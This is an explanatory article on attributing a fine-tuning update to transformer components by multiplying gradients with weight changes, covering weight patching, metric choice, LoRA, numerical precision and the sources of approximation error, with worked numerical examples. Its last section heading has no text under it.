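# Attributing a fine-tuning update to model components with gradient times weight change

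## What is being attributed, and to which parts of the model

Gradient-times-weight-change attribution estimates how much each part of a neural network contributed to a change in the network's behaviour after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose. The method needs the model from before and after fine-tuning, and a single number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a correct answer. Each part's score estimates how far the changes to that part alone would have moved this number. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these scores to look for where a model stores a new fact or skill and to decide which parts to examine with slower, more reliable tests.

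### Weights, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its output for a given text depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. We write θ for the full list of weights and R(θ) for the metric, the single number whose change we want to explain.

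The gradient of the metric, ∇R(θ), has one entry for each weight in θ. Each entry is the rate at which R changes when that weight moves slightly and every other weight stays fixed. The method is practical only because backpropagation computes all of these rates in a single backward pass through the model, which takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary run.

Training also depends on gradients. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which fine-tuning then trains further. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply inputs with the outputs they want, and an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how improbable those outputs are under the model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, which are scored with a reward. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient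 Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes the form now standard for reasoning tasks, in which an automatic checker compares the final answer with the right one or runs unit tests on the model's code. The training algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt, compares each response's reward with the group's average, and adjusts the weights to make the better responses more probable. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model.

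Both kinds of training produce a second list of weights, as long as the first. The fine-tuning update, Δθ, is the new list minus the old one. If the two models run on the same input with the same settings, any difference between their output probabilities comes from Δθ.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer carries a vector (a list of thousands of numbers) through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream. Each layer first adds the output of attention, then the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which some papers call a feed-forward network.

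Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them into the current token's stream. The MLP processes each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama models, in which a neuron's weights are one column in each of two input matrices, which together determine its number, and one row in an output matrix, which is the vector it adds.

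A component is any part of the network that receives its own score, and the investigator chooses the components. Sun and colleagues use attention heads and single neurons. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, use whole MLP layers and attention heads, but score them separately at each token position, so the same weights can matter at a person's name and not at the end of the sentence. Because many models share key and value matrices among several heads, Sun and colleagues assign each head only its query and output weights. This is a reasonable convention for comparing heads, but it leaves part of the update unassigned. Scores can account for the whole of Δθ only if every changed weight belongs to exactly one component, so the components must also include embeddings and normalisation weights.

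### Why the size of a change does not settle the matter

An obvious first step is to subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights afterward to see which ones changed. Supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models with their predecessors and found that supervised fine-tuning had left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged. In twelve models trained by RL, 36% to 92% were unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported a higher range for RL, 68.5% to 96%, in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. The two groups examined different models and used different tests for whether a weight had changed. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they lay within a fixed distance of each other, which Zhu and colleagues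 consider unreliable because the precision of a stored number depends on its size.

RL narrows the search less than the percentages suggest. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed layer by layer, the changed weights were spread over almost every matrix and only the normalisation layers were nearly untouched, so no head or MLP layer could be ruled out. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a less even distribution, with most RL updates in the intermediate layers. Rounding also explains much of the apparent sparsity. The usual 16-bit storage format cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size, and at the low learning rates of RL most single steps are smaller than that. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, although about 99% of the stored values stay the same from one step to the next. When Zhu and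 colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They think rounding is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes occur in much the same places from run to run.

Fine-tuning makes a great many changes, nearly everywhere in the model, so one approach is to rank components by how far their weights moved. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Affective Adaptation in Multimodal Foundation Models*, did this for 13 models fine-tuned on emotion-related tasks and found that MLP weights generally changed more than attention weights. They warn against treating the ranking as a measure of importance and note that their measure partly reflects the size of each matrix. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in instruction-tuned Llama models and also don't treat it as evidence of where the new ability lies.

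Experiments support this caution. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) compares selected and random subsets of the parameters in low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full ones. Both kinds of subset changed the effective weights by a similar amount, but the selected subsets shifted the model's predictions while the random ones barely changed them. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compares whole models, and reports that versions of Llama2-7b fine-tuned on different datasets differed in their safety behaviour but showed no significant differences in how far their parameters had moved.

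The reason is that distance leaves out the slope. A weight can move a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the metric. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) show this in *LCA* with a toy loss surface on which two parameters both move but one gets all the credit, because the slope along the other is zero. They add that measures of parameter motion depend on arbitrary choices in how one writes the network down. In a network with simple rectifying units (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero), doubling all the weights of one layer and halving those of the next doubles the first layer's update and halves the second's, without changing any output.

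The size of a weight change is still informative. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) ranked all the weight changes in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights by magnitude and applied only the largest ones to the original model. The top 10% produced most of the improvement in metacognitive ability (roughly, the model's knowledge of what it knows), and the smallest half added almost nothing. Very small changes can therefore often be ignored. But the top 10% still contains about 150 million weight changes, and the ranking doesn't show which of them produced the improvement.

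### Swapping in the real weights

Weight patching directly measures what one component's update does. We put that component's fine-tuned weights into the base model, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model on the same input to see how much the metric changes. The effect of component c is R(θ + Δθ_c) − R(θ), where R is the metric, θ is the base model's weights, and Δθ_c is the part of the update that belongs to c. This calculation involves no approximation. For example, suppose the fine-tuning data says that a man lives in Tokyo, and R is the log-probability of "Tokyo" after a sentence about him. The effect is then the patched model's log-probability minus the base model's.

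Even an exact experiment of this kind answers a narrow question, because the reverse experiment, which starts from the fine-tuned model and restores one component to its old weights, can give a very different result. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (Liao, Bao and Cao, 2026) reports both experiments on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after fine-tuning it to recognise patterns in synthetic financial charts. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Keeping only the updates to the attention layers' value and output matrices retained 81% of that gain, yet removing those updates and keeping all the others did not lower accuracy at all. The MLP updates alone recovered 99% of the gain. The two recoveries add up to about 180% of the gain, so the updates must overlap in what they do.

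Interaction is the part of the metric's change that appears only when two or more components change together, and here it is large and negative. Which components "produced" the new behaviour therefore depends on the state of the other components during the test. It also depends on the metric. In all five settings that Liao and colleagues studied, removing the value and output updates shrank the correct class's margin over its nearest rival, even on the charts, where accuracy had shown no effect.

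Weight patching is also slow, because each component needs its own run on every test input and a language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. On three consumer graphics cards, Sun and colleagues took about six and a half minutes to patch every head of a 3-billion-weight Llama model, which is manageable, but about 25 hours to patch its neurons one at a time. Patching the neurons of a 13-billion-weight model took more than 20 days.

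### The first-order score

The cheap estimate replaces all of those runs with slopes. For a small enough step, the change in a function is close to its slope multiplied by the length of the step, which is the first term of the function's Taylor expansion. Applied to the entire update and sorted by component, this gives

R(θ + Δθ) − R(θ) ≈ Σ_c ∇_c R(θ) · Δθ_c

Here ∇_c R(θ) is the part of the gradient that belongs to component c, and the dot product multiplies each slope by the change in the corresponding weight and adds up the results. The term for c is its first-order score, which estimates the effect of patching c alone into the base model. The score is positive if, judging by the local slopes, the component's update pushed the metric up, and negative if it pushed the metric down.

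Suppose one component has two weights, which moved by 0.3 and −0.2, and the metric's slopes along them are 0.01 and 0.02. Its score is 0.003 − 0.004 = −0.001. A second component's weights moved by only 0.02 and 0.01, but the slopes are 2 and 1, so its score is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The first component's weights moved about sixteen times as far as the second's, but their estimated effect on the metric is only a fiftieth as large.

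A single backward pass computes the slopes for every component at once, so the number of components hardly affects the running time. Sun and colleagues ran the 20-day neuron analysis in 28 seconds this way. The formula is only approximate because the metric is not a linear function of the weights. The remainder, which is the actual change in the metric minus the sum of all the scores, measures the total error, but errors in individual scores can cancel and leave a small remainder.

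Researchers have proposed this idea several times under different names. In 2019 Lan and colleagues multiplied each parameter's gradient by its change at every step of a training run, to divide the change in loss among individual parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, applies the same approximation to activations, the intermediate values that a model computes while it runs. It multiplies a gradient by the difference between a component's outputs in two runs. Feng and colleagues applied the approach to fine-tuned weights in December 2024. They defined an "informative score" as the exact gain from swapping in one component's new weights, then linearised it so that they could estimate it with a few forward and backward passes. Sun and colleagues arrived at essentially the same formula in April 2026. They call it first-order weight attribution and present it as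 the weight-space counterpart of attribution patching.

### Components and training examples

Training data attribution is a separate line of research into which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as scoring each training example by its importance to some output of the model. The ideal test for an example would be to retrain the model without it, or to train the model a little further with and without it, whereas the ideal test for a component is a weight swap, which needs no training.

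Data attribution and component attribution are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. The simplest data-attribution method Wei and colleagues describe multiplies the gradient of the output by the gradient of the loss on one training example, and sums the products over all the weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses a method even closer to component attribution. It scores training samples by the danger they pose to a model's safety behaviour, using the first-order expansion between an initial model and its fine-tuned counterpart, with the same Δθ. It uses the gradient of the loss on a single training sample and sums over all the weights to get one number for that sample. Component attribution uses the gradient of the metric and splits the sum by the part of the network each weight belongs to.

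Scoring components requires only the weights before and after fine-tuning, a metric and some inputs to measure it on, whereas scoring training examples requires access to those examples. An outsider can therefore compute component scores for any openly published pair of models, even if the developer has never released the fine-tuning data.

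## Choosing a metric and computing the scores

The arithmetic behind first-order scores is short. The metric needs more thought, because some natural choices make every score zero.

### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs and the metric R, and keep both fixed. The two models must receive exactly the same tokens, with no dropout or other randomness.
2. Run the base model on an input, compute R, and run a backward pass to get the gradient of R with respect to every weight.
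3. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights in 32-bit precision.
4. Multiply each entry of the gradient by the change in the same weight.
5. Add up the products that belong to each component.
6. Repeat this for every input and average each component's scores.
7. Run the fine-tuned model on the same inputs and compare the actual change in R with the sum of all the scores.

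Take a component with a single 2 × 2 weight matrix, and suppose that the backward pass and the subtraction give

gradient = [[0.2, −0.1], [0, 0.4]]

weight change = [[0.5, 1.0], [−2, 0.25]]

The four products are 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the component's score is 0.1. The largest change, −2, contributes nothing because the metric's gradient with respect to that weight is zero, while the smallest change, 0.25, contributes as much as any other. The products in the top row, 0.1 and −0.1, cancel, so if that row were a separate component, its score would be zero even though both of its weights affect the metric.

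The weight change is the same for every input, so averaging the gradients before multiplying gives the same result as averaging the scores afterwards. A single backward pass through the average metric of a batch is therefore enough to compute the average scores. But averaging hides differences between inputs. A component whose update raises the metric by 0.5 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half gets an average score of zero. Computing separate scores for each input reveals such cases, but takes one backward pass per input.

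The remainder is the actual change in the metric R minus the sum of the scores. If the log-probability of the answers rose by 4.0 on average and the scores sum to 3.6, the remainder is 0.4. A large remainder can come from curvature in the metric or from a bug. To tell which, one can add only 1% of the update to the base model and measure the change in R. The metric is close to linear over such a small step, so R should change by about 1% of the summed scores. If it doesn't, the code is probably pairing gradients with the wrong weights or leaving some weights out.

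### Metrics based on output tokens

Feng and colleagues use the log-probability of the answer's first token, which is enough for their datasets because every answer begins with a different token. For longer answers, we can feed the whole answer to the model and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This sum gives long answers more influence than short ones, and averaging over the tokens instead evens this out.

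*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that training samples with short responses tended to get higher scores, though they did not always do more damage to safety. It corrects for this by rescaling each sample's update to the same norm in every weight matrix. This rescaling would be a mistake in component attribution, because the scores would no longer add up to an estimate of the metric's change.

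A transformer's last operation is to turn logits, which are raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, into probabilities. For an answer token a with logit ℓ_a,

log p(a) = ℓ_a − log Σ_v exp(ℓ_v)

where v runs over the vocabulary. The slope of log p(a) is 1 − p(a) along the answer's own logit and −p(v) along the logit of any other token v. An update can therefore earn a positive score by raising the answer's logit or by lowering those of its competitors. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) works out what this means for an attention head. If we ignore any further processing by later layers, then to leading order the log-probability rises when the head writes more of the answer token's own vector, taken from the matrix that produces the logits. The slope 1 − p(a) shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the answer, which is a case of saturation.

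The logit difference, ℓ_a − ℓ_b, compares the answer with one chosen alternative, such as "Tokyo" with "Paris". It equals the logarithm of p(a)/p(b), and its slopes along the two logits are always 1 and −1, however certain the model is. It suits tasks with an obvious wrong answer. It doesn't depend on any other logit, so an update that makes "the" far more likely than either city can leave the metric unchanged.

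Accuracy is a poor metric for this method. It stays constant until the model's top choice changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers who care about accuracy have to attribute the change in a smooth metric instead, such as the logit difference, and then check that accuracy changed too.

### Why divergence from the base model fails

Sometimes we want to know which components changed the model's behaviour most, without naming a right answer. An obvious metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

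D(θ) = Σ_y π_base(y) log [π_base(y) / π_θ(y)]

Here y runs over possible outputs, π_base(y) is the base model's probability for y, and π_θ(y) is the probability under weights θ. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, so it has a minimum at the base model, and its gradient there is zero. The algebra also shows this. The gradient is −Σ_y π_base(y) ∇log π_θ(y), and since ∇log π = ∇π/π, at the base model it reduces to −Σ_y ∇π_θ(y). This sum is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

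If the metric is a smooth measure of distance from the base model, every first-order score is zero, however far the fine-tuned model has moved. The drift penalty in RL therefore adds nothing to the first-order scores when its reference model is the base model, so "reward minus penalty" ranks components exactly as the reward alone does.

Divergence from the fine-tuned model doesn't have this problem, because the base model does not minimize it. Sun and colleagues use the negative of this divergence, computed on the next token, to study components in later layers. The gradient of this negative divergence at the base model is Σ_y π_ft(y) ∇log π_θ(y), which averages the log-probability gradients of all tokens, weighting each by its probability under the fine-tuned model, π_ft.

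### Similarity to an internal direction

Some behaviours, such as following an instruction to answer in capital letters, affect a whole response and don't show up in any single token. Sun and colleagues therefore measure an internal state. They run the fine-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and average the difference in the residual stream at one token position, which gives a candidate direction for each layer. They then add each direction to the base model's residual stream and keep the one that restores most of the behaviour. The metric is the similarity between this direction and the base model's own residual stream at that layer and position.

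This metric needs no reference answer, but it depends on finding a good direction. Sun and colleagues tried it on IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether each instruction was followed, and obtained usable directions for only six tasks. They extracted each direction from one set of prompts and computed the scores on another, to avoid testing a direction on the examples that produced it.

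When the metric is computed from a vector at a chosen layer, components after that layer score exactly zero because they cannot affect the vector. Fine-tuning may still have changed those later layers in important ways, so Sun and colleagues use a different metric for them.

### Expected reward over sampled text

For a model trained by RL, the natural metric is the average reward of its own responses. If r(y) is the reward for response y,

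R(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y)

The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient. Using ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇R(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) r(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = E[r ∇log π]

where E is the average over responses sampled from the model. This is the policy gradient, the basis of most RL for language models. To estimate it, we sample responses from the base model, compute the gradient of each response's log-probability, multiply it by the reward, and average. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇log π is zero, and can make the estimate much less noisy.

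The factor π_θ(y) causes the difficulty. It multiplies each response's contribution by the base model's probability for that response, so behaviour that the base model almost never produces adds almost nothing to the scores. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the fine-tuned model solves it half the time, and a solution earns a reward of 1. The expected reward has risen by about 0.5. Assume, generously, that the log-probability of solving the problem rises linearly along the update. It then rises by the natural logarithm of 500,000, about 13.1, and the first-order scores for expected reward sum to 13.1 divided by a million, or about 0.000013.

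If that one behaviour were the only source of reward and we could compute the gradient exactly, the ranking of components would still be right, since every score would shrink by the same factor. In practice we have to sample, and a thousand responses from the base model have about a 0.1% chance of including a solution. So the estimate will almost always reflect only behaviours the base model already had, such as neater formatting that earns partial credit.

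We can avoid this problem by scoring fixed responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) collects the final model's responses to held-out prompts ("endpoints") and measures how improbable they are under earlier checkpoints (weights saved during training). The paper uses this to study training steps, but the log-probability of such responses under the base model also works as a metric for components. Its gradient has no factor of π_θ(y), so it can be large even for a rare response.

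Scores for a fixed response estimate which components made that text more probable, and the text includes phrasing and layout as well as the behaviour that earned the reward. One way to focus on the behaviour is to take a successful and a failed response to the same prompt and attribute the difference between their log-probabilities.

### Which weights belong to a component

In the notation of Sun and colleagues, each attention head has a block of columns in its layer's query matrix and a block of rows in the output matrix. The head's score is the sum of gradient times weight change over both blocks. This sum excludes key and value matrices that several heads share (grouped-query attention), because replacing them would alter every head in the group. We can score each shared pair separately. Some software reverses rows and columns. PyTorch stores the weights of linear layers transposed, so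 a head's query block consists of rows there.

Many current models use a type of MLP called SwiGLU, in which neuron j computes

h_j = SiLU(x · g_j) × (x · u_j)

and adds h_j d_j to the residual stream. Here x is the MLP's input, g_j and u_j are the neuron's columns in the gate and up matrices, and d_j is its row in the down matrix. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. The neuron's score is the sum over its gate, up and down weights.

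Reporting the three subtotals separately can be informative. Sun and colleagues ranked neurons using one part at a time and compared each ranking with the one from complete neurons. The gate or up weights alone recovered a substantial share of the full ranking, but the down weights alone recovered much less. So in the instruction-tuned models they studied, the ranking depends mainly on changes in when neurons respond.

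First-order scores add up exactly across levels, so a layer's MLP score is the sum of its neurons' scores plus any bias terms. Exact effects from weight patching don't add up this way, because the weight changes interact. A component with more weights has more terms in its sum, so a whole MLP layer may outrank a single head just because it is bigger. Comparisons are fairer between components of the same kind. If the model uses one matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, that matrix counts once, and its gradient already includes both uses.

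### Scores at each token position

The model applies the same weights at every token, but we can still estimate where in the text a weight change had its effect. Suppose a component multiplies its input x_t at token position t by a matrix W, giving y_t = W x_t, and let g_t be the gradient of R with respect to y_t. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is a sum over positions:

∇_W R = Σ_t g_t x_tᵀ

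Multiplying this entry by entry by the weight change ΔW and adding up gives

score = Σ_t g_t · (ΔW x_t)

Each term in the sum is the score at one position. The vector ΔW x_t is the change in the component's output if its input stays the same, and the dot product with g_t converts this into an estimated change in R. Even a large weight change scores zero at positions where the input is orthogonal to the directions ΔW acts on. The forward pass already computes every x_t and the backward pass every g_t, so positional scores need no extra passes, only enough memory to store these vectors.

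Names and phrases vary in token length, so positions may not line up when averaging scores over inputs. To align them, Feng and colleagues show scores for only the last two tokens of each name.

In attention, a score for the query matrix belongs to the attending token, while scores for the key and value matrices belong to the earlier tokens it attends to. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) derives the gradient for a simplified model with one head, using the probability of attending to one particular earlier token as the metric. The gradient is again a product of two vectors, one from the query side and one from the key side, multiplied by a factor that is zero when the head attends only to that token.

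### Low-rank adapters

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the small added matrices come in pairs, A and B. Where a pair accompanies an original matrix W, the model behaves as if its weights were

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

where r is the number of rows in A and α is a fixed scaling factor. The weight change is therefore (α/r) B A, and we multiply it by the gradient with respect to W in the base model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* prints the change with a minus sign, which contradicts its own definition of W′ and would reverse the sign of every score.

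It is tempting to treat A and B as the weights instead and multiply each one's gradient by its change, since training software already tracks them. This leaves part of the update out. B normally starts at zero, so that the adapter has no effect at first. If A starts at A₀ and the two matrices change by ΔA and ΔB, the full weight change is

ΔW = (α/r) (ΔB A₀ + ΔB ΔA)

While B is zero, A has no influence on the output and its gradient is zero, so the calculation in terms of A and B captures only ΔB A₀ and misses ΔB ΔA. The missing product is negligible for a single small training step, so *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* drops it when estimating the effect of one training sample. Over a whole fine-tuning run, A can change a great deal, and ΔB ΔA may be as large as ΔB A₀.

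Substituting BA into the positional formula gives a score of (α/r) (Bᵀg_t) · (A x_t) at position t. This is a dot product of two vectors of length r, often 64 or less, so we don't have to build the full matrix BA. To get the score of one head's query block, we use only the rows of B that belong to that head.

Adapters also restrict which components can have nonzero scores. If the developer attached them only to attention matrices, every MLP neuron has a weight change of zero and therefore a score of zero. These zeros result from the training set-up and don't show that the neurons are unimportant for the task.

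### Numerical precision

Fine-tuning often changes weights by less than a 16-bit number can represent. If the developer released 32-bit weights and we load them in bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, we round both models' weights before subtracting them. A weight that moved from 0.5 to 0.501 then appears unchanged, because the next bfloat16 number above 0.5 is about 0.504. Loading the weights in 32-bit precision avoids this. If the developer released only 16-bit weights, converting them to 32-bit cannot recover the lost digits, but the subtraction still gives the difference between the two published models, which is what we want to explain.

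Summing the products is riskier. A score may be the sum of millions of tiny numbers, and a 16-bit running total stops growing once each new term is too small to change it. If 0.001 is added to a bfloat16 total 10,000 times, the total stalls at 0.5 instead of reaching 10. Gradients accumulated over many inputs can stall in the same way, so both kinds of total should use 32 bits.

Rounding can distort the comparison with the actual change in the metric. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the model outputs logits of that size in bfloat16, rounding alone can shift a logit difference by about a tenth. When the actual change is that small, we have to run both models in 32-bit precision for the remainder to be meaningful.

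### Dividing by the total change

Raw scores are in the units of the metric, so they are hard to compare across tasks. Sun and colleagues divide each input's score by the gap G(x), which is the fine-tuned model's metric value on input x minus the base model's, and then average over inputs. A score of 0.2 then means that the component's update closes an estimated 20% of the gap. Since G(x) is a fixed number for each input, we can divide the metric by it before the backward pass and still process a whole batch at once.

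Dividing each input's score by its gap is unstable when the gap is small. Suppose a component scores 0.2 on two inputs with gaps of 1.0, and 0.05 on a third input with a gap of 0.01. The ratios are 0.2, 0.2 and 5, so the component appears to account for 180% of the change on average. Dividing the summed scores by the summed gaps gives 0.45/2.01, or about 22%. Negative gaps also make the ratios misleading, because a harmful (negative) score divided by a negative gap gives a positive ratio.

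Using one denominator for the whole dataset is safer because it rescales every component equally and preserves their ranking as long as the total gap is positive. If the inputs differ too much in scale for a shared denominator, we can normalize each input separately, setting a minimum gap in advance and reporting how many inputs fall below it. When fine-tuning hardly changed the metric on the dataset as a whole, percentages are misleading with either method, and raw scores are better.

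### A single step of gradient descent

The score has a simple form when fine-tuning consists of one step of plain gradient descent. With learning rate η and training loss L, the step is Δθ = −η∇L(θ), and the first-order score of component c becomes

−η ∇_c R(θ) · ∇_c L(θ)

After one plain gradient step, a component's score is a product of two gradients, one for the metric and one for the training loss. If the metric is the training loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, the score is η times the squared length of ∇_c L. This is never negative, so no component's update counts as harmful to the loss that produced it, and the components with the largest gradients get the highest scores. A negative score after one plain step therefore requires a metric that differs from the training objective, such as one computed on other inputs.

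Wang and colleagues tested the product of gradients for whole models. At successive checkpoints, they multiplied the gradient of the endpoint loss by the gradient of the training objective and compared the product with the actual change in endpoint loss after one step. The squared correlation was close to 1 for both direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and PPO, an RL algorithm. This is good evidence that the linear estimate works over one step at fine-tuning learning rates. It doesn't test individual components, and every estimate could be wrong by the same factor even if the correlation were perfect.

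Because gradients add, Wang and colleagues could also split the training objective into a part that makes some responses more probable and a part that makes others less probable. In PPO and the related algorithm GRPO, the second part mostly opposed the first, pushing the model away from the responses it would eventually give. The same split is possible within each component.

Influence functions, a standard tool for training data attribution, extend the product of gradients. They estimate how the final weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more. For a small extra weight ε on an example with loss ℓ, the estimated shift is −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The dot product of this shift and the metric's gradient gives the example's influence, and summing over only one component's weights gives that component's share. Feng and colleagues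 note that their score is related to these component-wise influence functions. The main difference is that component attribution uses the actual weight change, so it doesn't require estimating H.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee non-negative scores. Momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next, can move a weight in a direction that currently increases the loss, and weight decay shrinks weights regardless of the loss. Even with plain gradient descent, training over many steps adds up gradients from different points, while the score multiplies their sum by the slope at the starting point alone. If a weight's slope changes sign during training, its later steps can outweigh its early ones and give it a negative score, even if every step lowered the training loss.

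## Why the scores are only approximate

A first-order score uses the metric's slope at the base model for the whole update. But in a neural network the slope changes as the weights move, partly because of changes in the component itself and partly because of changes elsewhere. The next term of the Taylor expansion separates these two sources of error.

### Curvature and interaction

The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of the metric R, with a row and a column for every weight. The entry for weights i and j is the rate at which the slope along i changes when j moves. Including it in the expansion gives

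R(θ + Δθ) − R(θ) ≈ ∇R(θ) · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

If we sort the weights by component, the Hessian divides into blocks. H_cc relates the weights of component c to each other, and H_cd relates the weights of c to those of another component, d. Writing Δ_c for Δθ_c, the added term becomes

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ = Σ_c ½ Δ_cᵀ H_cc Δ_c + Σ_{c<d} Δ_cᵀ H_cd Δ_d

The terms with H_cc come from curvature within a single component c. The effect of patching c alone into the base model includes this curvature, so comparing that effect with the score shows the error the curvature causes. The terms with H_cd come from interactions between components c and d, which no test of a single component can detect.

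The same split holds exactly, without stopping at second order:

remainder = Σ_c (effect of patching c alone − score of c) + (total change − Σ_c effect of patching c alone)

The last bracket contains every interaction, including those among three or more components. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete account would need a run for every subset of the components, or 2ⁿ runs for n components. Even testing every pair among 1,000 heads would take 499,500 runs.

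An exact formula for the remainder appears in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, where Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) study how training on a new task damages an old one:

remainder = ∫₀¹ (1 − α) Δθᵀ H(θ + αΔθ) Δθ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the base weights to 1 at the fine-tuned weights. It follows that

|remainder| ≤ ½ M ‖Δθ‖²

where ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the update and M is the greatest curvature in any direction, at any point on the straight line between the two models. When an update is small, halving it halves the scores but roughly quarters the remainder, which is why the approximation works for small steps. We can't check every point on the line in a language model, so the bound is more useful for showing how the error scales than for calculating it.

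The bound assumes that R has second derivatives everywhere on the line, which isn't true for simple rectifying units. For example, if R = max(0, w) and w moves from −1 to 1, the slope at the start is zero and the second derivative is zero wherever it exists, yet R rises by 1. The SiLU function in Llama's neurons is smooth, so it doesn't cause this problem.

### Two weights that multiply

Suppose R = w₁w₂ and each weight is a component. At the base values (1, 1), R is 1 and its slope along each weight is 1, so each score equals the change in that weight. An update of (0.1, 0.2) gives scores that sum to 0.3, while R actually changes by 1.1 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.32. An update of (1, 2), ten times larger, gives scores that sum to 3, while R changes by 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The gap between the actual change and the sum of the scores grows 100 times, from 0.02 to 2.

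Each score equals the change in R when only its own weight is updated. Raising w₁ from 1 to 2 while w₂ stays at 1 increases R by 1, and raising w₂ from 1 to 3 while w₁ stays at 1 increases it by 2. R is linear in each weight separately, so the whole remainder is the interaction, Δ₁ × Δ₂. An investigator who checked the scores by patching one component at a time would find that they match and still miss 40% of the change. There is no unique way to divide the missing 2 between the weights, because different paths from the old weights to the new divide it differently.

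The scores miss the whole change in R if both weights start at zero. An update of (1, 1) then raises R from 0 to 1, but both slopes are zero at the starting point, and changing either weight alone does nothing. Something similar could happen in a transformer if fine-tuning taught an early head to write a new signal into the residual stream and a later head to read it. Both heads would score close to zero, and patching either one alone into the base model would have almost no effect. But restoring either head's old weights in the fine-tuned model would remove the behaviour.

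Whether an error counts as interaction depends on how we group weights into components. If w₁ and w₂ belonged to a single component, its score for the larger update would be 3 and its patching effect would be 5, so testing that component alone would reveal the error.

### A metric that levels off

Suppose a model has only two possible answers. Let s be the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, and let R be the log-probability of the right answer. Then R = log σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is the logistic function. If fine-tuning raises s from −2 to 4, the right answer's probability rises from 12% to 98%, and R rises from −2.13 to −0.02, a change of 2.11.

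The slope of R along s is 1 − σ(s), which is 0.8808 at the base model. Multiplying this slope by the rise of 6 in s gives a predicted change in R of 5.28, which is impossible because it would give the answer a probability of more than 23. At the fine-tuned model the slope is only 0.018, which gives a predicted change of 0.11. The actual change is 2.11. R saturates as s rises, so the first half of the update, from s = −2 to s = 1, produces 1.81 of that change.

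Adding the second-order term at the base model lowers the prediction from 5.28 to 3.39, which is still far too high because the curvature changes between the base and fine-tuned models. The curvature's magnitude is 0.105 at the base model and peaks at 0.25 where s is 0. Using the peak value gives a bound of 4.5 on the first-order error, which covers the actual remainder of −3.18. Using the base model's curvature by mistake would give a bound of 1.89, which is too small to cover it.

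Saturation doesn't always make the ranking wrong. If one component raises s by 4 and another raises it by 2, their scores are 3.52 and 1.76, which have the same 2:1 ratio as their contributions to s. But patching them separately raises R by 2.00 and 1.43, a total of 3.43, while patching both together raises it by only 2.11. Saturation has created a negative interaction in R between two components whose contributions to s add up. A ceiling on accuracy could likewise explain some of the overlap that Liao and colleagues found between updates to different parts of CLIP.

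Averaging over inputs can change the ranking of components, because the scores are most inflated on inputs where the update takes the model from wrong to confidently right. A component that matters mainly on those inputs therefore scores too high. Using the logit difference as the metric avoids this source of error. In the example, the logit difference is s itself, whose slope is always 1, so the predicted rise of 6 is exact.

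### Taking the gradient at the base or the fine-tuned end

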